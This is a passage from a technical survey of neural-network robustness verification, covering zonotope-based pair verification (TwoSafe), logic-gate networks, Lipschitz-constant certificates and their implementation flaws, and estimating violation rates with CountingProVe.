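VHAGaR finds exact answers when it finishes. TwoSafe, the 2026 tool by Athavale and colleagues, uses approximation instead, and can verify much larger networks than their 2024 method. It represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. For the two-input network from the first section, the inputs are

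x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂

The first ReLU receives x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂. This is never negative, so it passes through unchanged. The second receives x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, which can have either sign. A zonotope can't describe its output exactly, so the verifier uses half of the input plus an error term with a new variable, 0.25 + 0.25e₃. The sum of the two outputs is

1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

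This is at most 2.5, whereas interval arithmetic gave 3. The bound is tighter because both ReLU outputs contain e₁ and e₂, so they can't reach their maxima independently. Athavale and colleagues print 0.5 for both constants in the error term. Those values are still sound, but they make the error term twice as wide as necessary, and the bound is 3 again.

For pairs of inputs, TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for x, one for y and one for x − y. Tracking the difference separately keeps its zonotope small, as in the twin encoding. This technique comes from a tool that compares two networks on the same input, where the difference starts at 0. For robustness, the inputs differ, so the starting zonotopes have to describe every pair within ε of each other.

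The obvious ways to do this fail. Take one input between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1:

- If x and y are both 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and the difference is 0.1e₂, the formulas for x and y make them equal. The verifier then misses every real perturbation, so its proofs are unsound.
- If x and y have separate variables, subtracting them gives a difference of up to 1, ten times too large. Giving the difference a third variable limits it to 0.1, but the verifier then can't relate it to x or y, and later bounds become looser.
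- If y is x + 0.1e₂, then y ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. The verifier may report counterexamples outside the region. Shrinking the range of x to prevent this would leave out valid inputs.

TwoSafe instead gives x and y a common point and lets each move away from it by up to ε/2:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂

y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃

x − y = 0.05e₂ − 0.05e₃

The formulas allow exactly those pairs of inputs that lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues call this a halo encoding, because the possible inputs form a halo around each common point. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the proof that it covers exactly the right pairs.

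At the output, a linear program tests the confidence condition. For each choice of two different classes j and k, it asks whether some values of the variables satisfy three conditions:

- in the zonotope for x, class j leads every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ))
- in the zonotope for y, class k leads every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), or by at least 0 for the one-input property
- the difference between the two sets of scores agrees with the difference zonotope

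If no choice of classes has a solution, the property holds. The margin condition admits some inputs whose confidence is below τ, as low as 0.69 with five classes and τ = 0.9. These extra inputs can make a proof fail but can't make it wrong. When the program has a solution, TwoSafe runs the actual network on a candidate pair before it reports a counterexample.

If the result is inconclusive, the tool splits the range of one variable and tries again. Splitting e₁ at 0 gives one part where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 and another where both lie between 0.45 and 1. The parts overlap by exactly ε, so no pair is lost at the border.

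### What TwoSafe proved

The tests used a limit of two hours and 32 GB of memory. The region was the whole normalised input box for LHC, a network that classifies particles at CERN, and for HAR, which uses sensor data to recognise activities such as walking. For ACAS Xu, it was a smaller box with narrow ranges for three of the five inputs.

| Network | ε | τ | One-input property | Two-input property |
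|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC, 16 inputs, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved in 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved in 6,742 s | proved in 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| HAR, 561 inputs, 500 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
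| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample in 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.7 | out of memory | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved in 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved in 2.5 s | proved in 7 s |

The Marabou-based method from 2024 succeeded only on a tiny network for law school records. On that network, TwoSafe proved the one-input property in roughly a third less time and the two-input property in about the same time. The older method timed out or reported false counterexamples on LHC and ACAS Xu, and it ran out of memory on HAR.

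Verification time depends on more than network size. The HAR network has the most inputs and the most ReLUs, yet TwoSafe proved its properties without any splits. Its training included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which makes a network easier to verify. ACAS Xu has only five inputs but six hidden layers, and approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer. Proving the two-input property for ACAS Xu took 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6.

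We can infer one of the missing results from the relation between the two properties. For HAR at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, the search for a one-input proof ran out of memory. But the tool found a pair of inputs that violates the two-input property at that setting, and any such pair also violates the one-input property, so no one-input proof exists there.

Proving the stronger, one-input property also proves the two-input property, so trying it first can save time. On LHC at τ = 0.9, the one-input proof took 0.7 seconds and the two-input proof took 38 seconds.

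### Networks made of logic gates

Another way to make verification easier is to change the network. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* applies the one-input property to networks of logic gates, which have no weights or ReLUs. Each gate, such as AND or XOR, takes two binary inputs. The wiring is random and fixed, and training chooses which of the 16 possible operations each gate performs.

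The inputs must also be bits. A numerical column is divided into up to 20 buckets, and a value in a higher bucket switches on more bits. ε is then the maximum number of buckets a value can move. The chain argument still applies, with each step moving a value by one bucket, so a network whose label depends on a numerical column can't pass without a confidence condition.

Each class has a block of output bits, and its score is the number of ones in that block. Confidence is the winning score divided by the total number of ones. This calculation uses no exponentials, so there is no softmax error, and extra classes don't make the result less precise. The whole property becomes a logical formula about two copies of the network. To compare scores, the formula sorts the bits in each block so that the block with more ones has a one in a later position. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false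 values that satisfy a formula, can then decide the property exactly.

The experiments used five tabular datasets and networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates. For each network, the solver searched for the lowest safe confidence threshold to within 0.05. The fairness tests compared records that differ only in a sensitive attribute. In these tests, the solver finished within eight hours for every dataset except German Credit, where it timed out on most networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Adding gates to the last layer slowed the proofs much more than adding them to earlier layers, because a larger last layer allows more possible confidence values.

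Accuracy was comparable to or higher than that of the small ReLU networks from 2024. On the census data, the largest networks reached 83%, compared with 77%. The paper doesn't directly compare speed because its authors couldn't reproduce the 2024 running times, even after corresponding with the earlier team. Some queries that had reportedly taken less than a minute took several minutes. The results cover only small tables, and more complex tasks such as image classification remain future work.

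### Thresholds that few inputs reach

Raising τ makes every version of the property easier to satisfy, because fewer inputs count as confident. If no input reaches the threshold, the property holds trivially. On ACAS Xu, the proof at τ = 0.99 was 37 times faster than at 0.7, partly because it had fewer inputs to cover.

TwoSafe runs the network on the centre of each zonotope to check whether its confidence exceeds the threshold for any input. It found such an input for every network except ACAS Xu, which may have none. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for ACAS Xu could therefore be vacuous, but kept the results because the network is a standard benchmark.

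A SAT solver can check whether any record is above the threshold. In the logic-gate experiments, this check found the vacuous census proofs mentioned earlier, in which values could move by four or five buckets. With five income classes instead of two, at least some networks had records above the threshold.

A confidence threshold can be too high to be useful even if some inputs reach it. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues tested whether changing only a person's recorded ethnicity could flip a prediction of reoffending. At τ = 0.99, they still found a case where it did. At τ = 0.999, they proved that it could not, and the proof took nearly three hours. A court could rely on that proof only for predictions with confidence above 99.9%.

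So a proof should come with the share of realistic inputs whose margin exceeds its threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compare the threshold with the largest margin in a dataset, which helps but shows only whether the most confidently classified images might exceed it. Counting the test inputs above the threshold would take one ordinary run of the network per input, a negligible amount of computation compared with the proof.

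### Confident inputs next to a boundary

Another objection is that confidence is a poor indicator of stability. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at an input while its scores change arbitrarily fast around that input. The paper uses this result to criticise training methods that attack only examples with small margins.

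A network's confidence does not indicate how close an input is to the decision boundary. For example, if we multiply the toy network's scores by 100, the input 0.1 has a margin of 10 and a confidence of 0.99995, but a change of just over 0.1 flips its label.

This is a good reason not to trust confidence without a proof, but a proof is still valid. If a network is confident next to a boundary, the one-input property fails at that level of confidence, so a sound verifier can't prove it. The label can also be stable where the scores change fast. At x = 3, the scaled scores change as fast as at x = 0.1, but the label stays the same for any change to x smaller than 3.

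The objection is stronger against softmax thresholds than against margins. On the scaled network, the safe margin at ε = 1.5 is 150. The corresponding confidence is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which leaves no usable τ. The margin threshold still separates the safe inputs from the unsafe ones, and it is 37.5% of the largest possible margin, the same as before scaling.

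None of the three properties refers to the true label, so a network that confidently classifies every 5 as a 6 can satisfy all of them.

### Rejecting doubtful predictions

The two-input property allows a small change to turn a confident, correct prediction into a low-confidence, wrong one. Athavale and colleagues defend this with the example of a dog picture that a network labels "dog" with 95% confidence. Changing a few pixels switches the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. If the system rejects every prediction below 80% and refers it to a person, it won't act on the "cat" label. They argue that the one-input property is therefore stricter than such a system needs.

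The argument depends on the system rejecting low-confidence outputs. If the system acts on the top label whatever its confidence, it treats the altered picture as a cat, and the two-input property offers no protection. The rejection threshold must also be at least as high as the verified one. If the proof uses a threshold of 0.8 but the system rejects only outputs below 0.6, an attacker can aim for a wrong label with a confidence of 0.7.

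Rejection also has a drawback. The two-input property doesn't limit how many inputs a small change can push below the confidence threshold, so an attacker may be able to send a large share of cases to human reviewers. This is a nuisance for a photo service, but a collision-avoidance system has to give the pilot an instruction within seconds, so a rejected prediction may be as bad as a wrong one. The one-input property suits such a system better because it requires the same label whether or not the network is still confident on the altered input.

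## Bounding the whole network with a Lipschitz constant

Each search for a safe margin in the previous section applied to one perturbation limit. A Lipschitz constant gives a safe margin for every ε at once, and we can bound it from the network's weights without searching over inputs. For two classes a and c, it is a number K_ac such that, for all inputs x and y,

|lead(x) − lead(y)| ≤ K_ac · d(x, y), where lead(x) = s_a(x) − s_c(x)

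Suppose a is the winning class at x. At any input within ε of x, its lead over c is at least lead(x) − K_ac·ε. So no input within ε gets a different label if

s_a(x) − s_c(x) > K_ac · ε for every other class c

The certified radius is the smallest ratio of a lead to its Lipschitz constant, and it is never larger than the true radius ρ(x). On the toy network, the lead of A over B is x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 and the certified radius is |x|, which equals the true radius.

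The inequality holds for all pairs of real vectors, so it covers any region. This section uses L2 distances because Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (*Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, 2021) found that the usual way of bounding the constant is too loose for L-infinity. An L2 certificate still covers a small L-infinity box. For an image with 784 pixels, an L2 radius of 1.58 covers every change of up to 1.58/√784 = 0.056 per pixel.

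### Multiplying the gains of the layers

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard. An upper bound is much easier to compute, because we can treat each layer separately. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds constants and applies ReLUs. As in the twin encoding, the constants cancel when we compare two inputs, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. Only W can make the difference longer, and the largest factor by which it can do so is called its spectral norm.

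Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two classes, with these matrices (a semicolon separates the rows):

W₁ = (2 0; 0 1), W₂ = (3 0; 0 4)

The hidden values are h₁ = max(0, 2x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and the scores are 3h₁ for A and 4h₂ for B. Now change the input by a vector of length at most ε:

- W₁ has a spectral norm of 2, so the hidden values change by a vector of length at most 2ε.
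- The lead of A over B is 3h₁ − 4h₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it changes by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5 times that length.

The product is K_AB = 2 · 5 = 10. At x = (1, 0.5), the scores are 6 and 2, so the lead is 4 and the certified radius is 4/10 = 0.4. The true radius is larger. Around x the lead is 6x₁ − 4x₂, which changes by at most √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2 per unit of distance, so the nearest boundary point is 4/7.2 ≈ 0.55 away.

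Some certificates use coarser constants. Bounding each score separately gives constants of 6 for A and 8 for B. If A falls and B rises as fast as these bounds allow, the lead shrinks at a rate of 14, which gives a radius of 0.29. We can also bound the whole score vector, whose constant is at most 2 · 4 = 8. A change of length r in this vector can change the lead by up to √2·r, so the divisor is 8√2 ≈ 11.3 and the radius is 0.35. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for other norms. For L-infinity, the factor is 2 instead of √2, which is the 2η rule with η equal to the constant times ε.

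### A class for abstaining

Leino and colleagues built the certificate into the classifier. They add an "abstain" class, whose score is the highest that any competitor reaches after a head start of K_ac·ε:

s_abstain(x) = max over c ≠ a of (s_c(x) + K_ac · ε)

The network gives its usual label a only if s_a(x) is higher than this score, in which case we say it accepts x. Every accepted input passes the certificate above, so its label is stable within ε.

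This makes a new definition of global robustness possible:

for all x, y: if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(y), or the network abstains on x or y

The definition avoids the problem with the original pair condition because the network can abstain along its decision boundaries. On the toy network with ε = 1.5, it abstains wherever |x| is at most 1.5, which is 37.5% of the domain from −4 to 4. Accepted inputs with label A lie above 1.5 and those with label B lie below −1.5, so any two accepted inputs with different labels are more than 3 apart, although the definition only requires them to be more than 1.5 apart.

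The extra distance occurs in any network, because accepted inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. If two of them were at most 2ε apart, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need to have both labels, which is impossible.

Running the certificate with ε/2 is therefore enough, as Leino and colleagues prove. The toy network then abstains only where |x| is at most 0.75, which is 18.75% of the domain. The two settings accept the same inputs as the one-input and two-input properties did at their lowest thresholds, and they differ in the same way. With ε/2, a change within the limit can still flip the original label of an accepted input, but the network then abstains.

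A network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so training has to reward accepted, correct answers. Leino and colleagues do this by treating "abstain" as an ordinary class that is never the right answer. A standard classification loss then penalises the network for every training input that it misclassifies or can't certify. Since the abstain score includes the constants, training can reduce the loss by making the network less steep or by increasing the leads.

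They compared this with ordinary training. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and certifies:

| Test set and ε | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | With abstain class | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
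| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | With abstain class | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | With abstain class | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The true share of inputs that are both correct and robust lies between the values in the last two columns, which differ by 19 percentage points for MNIST.

### One constant, a different margin for each input

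The constants are fixed once training ends and hold for the whole domain. They guarantee that any input whose leads exceed K_ac·ε, including one nobody has tested, keeps its label within ε. We have to run the network on an input to find out whether it meets this condition.

Certified accuracy is therefore still a test-set average. The 62.8% for MNIST means that 6,280 test images have proofs. For other handwritten digits it is only a statistical estimate, and the true figure could be much lower for digits from another source. The share of inputs on which the network abstains is also a test-set average, unless we can measure it over the whole domain, as we can for the toy network.

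The check is fast enough to run on every input in a deployed system. Leino and colleagues certified the entire CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for a method that computes a separate local constant around each image.

### Why the product is loose

In the two-layer example, the product was 10 and the true constant about 7.2. The first layer stretches x₁ the most, but the lead depends more strongly on h₂, so no single change to the input can have the maximum effect through both layers. If W₁ stretched both coordinates by 2, the lead would be 6x₁ − 8x₂ where both ReLUs are active. It could then change by 10 per unit of distance, and the product would equal the true constant.

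A deep network can have such a mismatch between every pair of neighbouring layers, and the losses multiply. Leino and colleagues measured the result by searching for pairs of inputs between which a lead changes as fast as possible:

| Network | Product bound | Fastest change found anywhere | Average fastest change near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
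| MNIST, with abstain class | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, with abstain class | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

With a constant of 54,000, certifying an MNIST image at ε = 1.58 would require a lead of about 85,000. After training with the abstain class, a lead of 3.6 is enough. The search can miss faster changes, so the true constants may be closer to the product bounds than they appear in the table.

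Even a tight product would not be enough for an ordinary network, because the network itself is steep in places. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 image, and it fell from 10.2 at the image to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

The global constant must allow for the steepest place in the entire domain, which may be far from any realistic image. Local constants avoid this, but Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of inputs, some other classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them with one global constant. This classifier's score grows with the distance from the boundary at the same rate everywhere. The proof builds the classifier by looking up each point's nearest labelled input, so it doesn't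 show that training can find such a network or that the network would work well on new data.

### Layers that preserve length

Designers can limit the constant in advance instead of relying on training to reduce it. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches no direction more than another and cannot cause a mismatch. A network made of orthogonal matrices and activations that never increase the distance between two inputs has a constant of at most 1 for its whole score vector.

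Brau and colleagues describe several ways to get such matrices. A penalty during training pushes the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Another option is to compute the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Lai and colleagues use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and training can choose V freely, as long as its columns are independent. If V is a single column, W is a mirror reflection. For V = (1, 1), it swaps the two coordinates and reverses their signs, which leaves the length unchanged.

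ReLUs lose some of the benefit because they shrink many differences. Many of these networks instead use MinMax, which takes two values and outputs them in increasing order. In Leino and colleagues' experiments, switching from ReLU to MinMax raised certified accuracy from 51.9% to 62.8% on MNIST and from 51.0% to 58.4% on CIFAR-10.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use orthogonal matrices from the start and change the training step so that they stay orthogonal. This is cheap enough for networks with up to two billion parameters. These are their results for the largest network on each dataset:

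| Dataset | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 has risen from 58.4% in 2021 to 81.7%. But this radius is small. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, alters each by less than one brightness step out of 255.

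Networks trained for larger radii lose more accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a second ImageNet network for ε = 1, about seven times the radius in the table. Its accuracy was 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the first network, and its certified accuracy was 22.4%. The same trade-off appears between methods. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, an older design had the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Its certified accuracy was 49.0% and its ordinary accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 43.3% and 85.0% for the largest network by Hu and colleagues in that comparison.

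Lai and colleagues attribute part of this drawback to limited capacity. A network whose output can't change quickly has trouble giving every training image a large margin, so they use a loss that stops rewarding margins once they are large. More data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

Transformers remain difficult to bound because their attention layers multiply functions of the input by each other, so the rate of change has no upper limit over all inputs. Replacement layers with a finite Lipschitz constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

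### When the constant is too small

All these certificates depend on the constant being a true upper bound. If a program computes a constant that is too small, it certifies inputs that are not robust.

A certificate needs an upper bound on the spectral norm, but power iteration, the usual algorithm for computing it, gives estimates that never exceed the true value. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and measures how much W lengthens the current vector, which cannot be more than the spectral norm. For W₁ in our example, starting from (1, 1), the first three estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, and the true value is 2. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1. The Lipschitz constant for the example would then be 5 instead of 10, and the certified radius at (1, 0.5) would be 0.8, although the boundary is only 0.55 away.

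Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three further flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues had released:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length of each vector before rescaling it. With very small weights, this shrank the vector at every step and made the estimated norm too low.
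- If several classes tied for the highest score, the program left all of them out when it computed the abstain score. An input with equal scores for all classes therefore got a certificate for any ε, although it lies exactly on a decision boundary.
- With extremely small weights, rounding produced a constant of 0, so every input got a certificate.

An attacker could exploit the first flaw without changing what the network does. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary MNIST network while doubling those of the next. The program then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

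Their own certifier uses a method from *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023), which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing W with WᵀW squares the spectral norm, so the square root of the new Frobenius norm is also an upper bound, usually a tighter one. For W₁, the starting bound is √5 ≈ 2.236, and repeating this step gives (√17)^(1/2) ≈ 2.031 and (√257)^(1/4) ≈ 2.001. The certificate remains valid if the iteration stops early, though it is more conservative.

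Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs. They proved that the computed constants are upper bounds, and that if the program certifies a score vector, every input that produces that vector has the same label as all points within ε of it. The proof takes a few standard facts about norms as axioms. The program calculates with exact fractions, and where it cuts off digits to save time, it adds a bound on the resulting error.

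| Network | ε | Accuracy | Time to compute constants | Certified | Certified and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 17 minutes | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 20 minutes | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 19 hours | 46.12% | 35.95% |

Once the Lipschitz constants are known, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. The proof lowers certified accuracy only slightly, with the figures in the last column at most 0.22 percentage points below those from the unverified program. The certifier loses more accuracy because it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its CIFAR-10 network is far less accurate than the one by Hu and colleagues.

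The proof also assumes that the network itself calculates exactly, but deployed networks round their results. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether the constants are loose enough to cover the rounding error. For all three networks, a search found certified inputs whose label changed within the certified distance, but only at distances of about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. At the usual values of ε, it found no such failures among the certified test images.

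An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and added constants don't affect the Lipschitz constant. But in the usual 32-bit format, numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so small differences between hidden values disappear. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that distance that the network labeled differently. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

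A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier instead calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within ε of the input, and requires the lead to exceed K_ac·ε plus that amount. It rejected all the false certificates, and certified accuracy fell only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. It also computes the spectral norms in floating point with a bound on the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions. Murray checked the underlying theory with a proof assistant, but the tests used an unverified Python implementation, which could still contain coding errors like those in the 2021 program.

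## Counting and measuring the inputs that fail

A verifier needs only one counterexample to refute a property, so its verdict is the same whether one input fails or a million do. The ACAS Xu system consists of 45 networks, each of which scores the possible advisories and recommends the one with the lowest score. One of its standard properties requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Marzari and colleagues point out that this property fails for 34 of the 45 networks. An engineer can't tell from a yes-or-no verdict which of the 34 fails least often.

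The violation rate is the fraction of a region that fails. It is a ratio of counts if the region has finitely many inputs, and a ratio of volumes if the region is continuous. On the toy network, let R be the inputs within 1.5 of x = 1, which run from −0.5 to 2.5, and let an input fail if it gets label B. The inputs below 0 fail, so the violation rate is 0.5 ÷ 3, or one sixth. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 50 of the 301 inputs fail, which is 16.6%. The network isn't locally robust at x = 0.1 either, but the violation rate within 1.5 of that point is 1.4 ÷ 3, or 47%.

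### Failing inputs and inputs with failing neighbours

The share of inputs that fail is easy to confuse with the share that have a failing input nearby. Suppose the correct boundary on the toy network were at −1 instead of 0. The network would then be wrong between −1 and 0, one eighth of the range from −4 to 4. But at ε = 1.5, every input between −2.5 and 1.5, half of the range, would have a wrongly labelled input within that distance. Adversarial frequency is a share of the second kind, because it counts inputs that have a neighbour with another label.

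One run of the network shows whether x itself fails. To find out whether x has a failing neighbour, we have to search all the inputs within ε, and a single such search is already NP-complete. Computing the second share therefore involves a search inside the count. Counting the pairs of x and a failing neighbour y would give the wrong answer, because it would count x once for each failing neighbour. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) describes the operation we need, projected counting, which counts the values of some variables for which the other variables can complete a solution.

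The three tools described below, CountingProVe, NPAQ and PREMAP, all measure the inputs that fail.

### Why counting is harder than finding one failure

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are instead of whether there is one. A #P-complete problem is one of the hardest in this class, so a fast algorithm for it would make every problem in the class fast to solve. Counting solutions is at least as hard as checking whether one exists, since a count above zero shows that one does. It can also be much harder. For example, making every variable true always satisfies a logical formula without negations, but counting all the formula's solutions is intractable.

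Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete. They reuse the construction by Katz and colleagues that turns a 3-SAT formula with n clauses into a network, and they count an input as a violation if the network outputs n. Proving NP-completeness only required that a violation exist exactly when the formula has a solution, but a proof about counting requires a one-to-one match between solutions and violations. If each input value is 0 or 1, the input is an assignment of true and false to the variables, and the network outputs n exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. The number of violations therefore equals the number of solutions, and counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas is known to be #P-complete.

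The match depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. Take the formula "(p or not q) and (q or not p)", which has two solutions, one with both variables true and one with both false. The construction turns it into

(1 − max(0, q − p)) + (1 − max(0, p − q)) = 2 − |p − q|

The output is 2 exactly when p = q. If p and q can each be only 0 or 1, two of the four input pairs are violations, a rate of 50%. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 101 of the 10,201 pairs are violations, or about 1%. In the continuous square, the violations form a line, which has no area, so the rate is 0. A violation rate on a grid therefore depends on the step size and should be reported with it.

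Computing volumes is no easier than counting. Computing the volume of a polytope (a bounded shape with flat sides) from its linear inequalities is #P-hard. According to the survey by Zhang, Ge and Ma, one exact method is very efficient at around ten dimensions but may run out of memory with slightly more.

### Splitting the region until every part is settled

We can compute the exact rate with any complete verifier by using it to check whether a box contains any input that fails and whether it contains any that passes. If no input fails, the box adds nothing to the rate, and if none passes, the whole box counts as failing. Otherwise, we cut the box in half and repeat both checks on each half.

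On the toy network, we start with the inputs from −0.5 to 2.5. After halving the mixed part three times, everything above 0.25 passes, everything below −0.125 fails, and only the part between them is still mixed. The violation rate is therefore between 12.5% and 25%. Halving never lands on the boundary at 0, so in a continuous region the process would go on forever. On a grid, it stops once every part contains only passing or only failing inputs.

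Marzari and colleagues tested this method on networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. It took between three and four hours on networks with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five.

### CountingProVe: following one random branch

CountingProVe, by the same authors, follows a single branch of this splitting process and estimates the total from it. It takes a network, a box of inputs and a property. One run has five steps:

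1. Sample failing inputs in the current box and cut the box at their median along one coordinate, so that each side contains about half of the failures.
2. Toss a coin to choose one side, and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the box is small enough for the exact method, then count the failures in it.
4. Double this count once for every cut, and divide by the number of inputs in the original box.
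5. Multiply the result by 2^−β, a safety factor just below 1.

The tool makes t runs and returns the lowest result as a lower bound on the violation rate.

On the toy network, the failing inputs run from −0.5 to 0, so the first cut is at about −0.25. Each side contains failures over a length of 0.25, so whichever side the coin selects, the estimate is 2 × 0.25 ÷ 3, or one sixth, which is the correct rate. A bad cut at x = 1 would put all the failures on the left, so the estimate would be one third or zero, depending on the coin. The average of the two would still be one sixth.

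The average estimate equals the true rate for any choice of cuts, because each failing input survives s coin tosses with probability 2^−s. After the safety factor, the average result is 2^−β times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, the probability that one run overestimates the rate is therefore at most 2^−β. The lowest of t independent results is too high only if all of them are, which has a probability of at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this limit is 2^−7, or 0.8%. Bad cuts can make the bound on the rate loose, but the 0.8% limit still holds.

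To get an upper bound on the share of inputs that fail, the tool computes a lower bound on the share that pass and subtracts it from 1. Marzari and colleagues report a confidence of at least 99% for the resulting interval. But each of the two bounds can be wrong with a probability of up to 0.8%, so the probability that both are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 98.4%.

| Network | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Interval from CountingProVe | Time |
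|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 64 ReLUs | 55.22% | 196 minutes | 54.13% to 57.5% | 34 minutes |
| 5 inputs, 64 ReLUs | unknown | over 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22% | 124 minutes |
| 10 inputs, 64 ReLUs | unknown | over 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu network 2.7, 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | unknown | over 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |

The last row concerns the property that 34 ACAS Xu networks violate. Marzari and colleagues suggest using violation rates to select the safest of several networks, but these results don't show which of the 34 is safest, because all their intervals overlap. The highest lower bound is 2.35% and the lowest upper bound is 2.50%.

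CountingProVe is also a poor way to show that a rate is zero, which an ordinary verifier can prove. For another ACAS Xu property, which holds for all 45 networks, the tool returned intervals such as 0% to 2.26%. Even with perfect cuts, the safety factor for β = 0.02 leaves an upper bound of 1.4%. A smaller β would tighten the interval but would require more runs for the same confidence.

### NPAQ: counting the solutions of a formula

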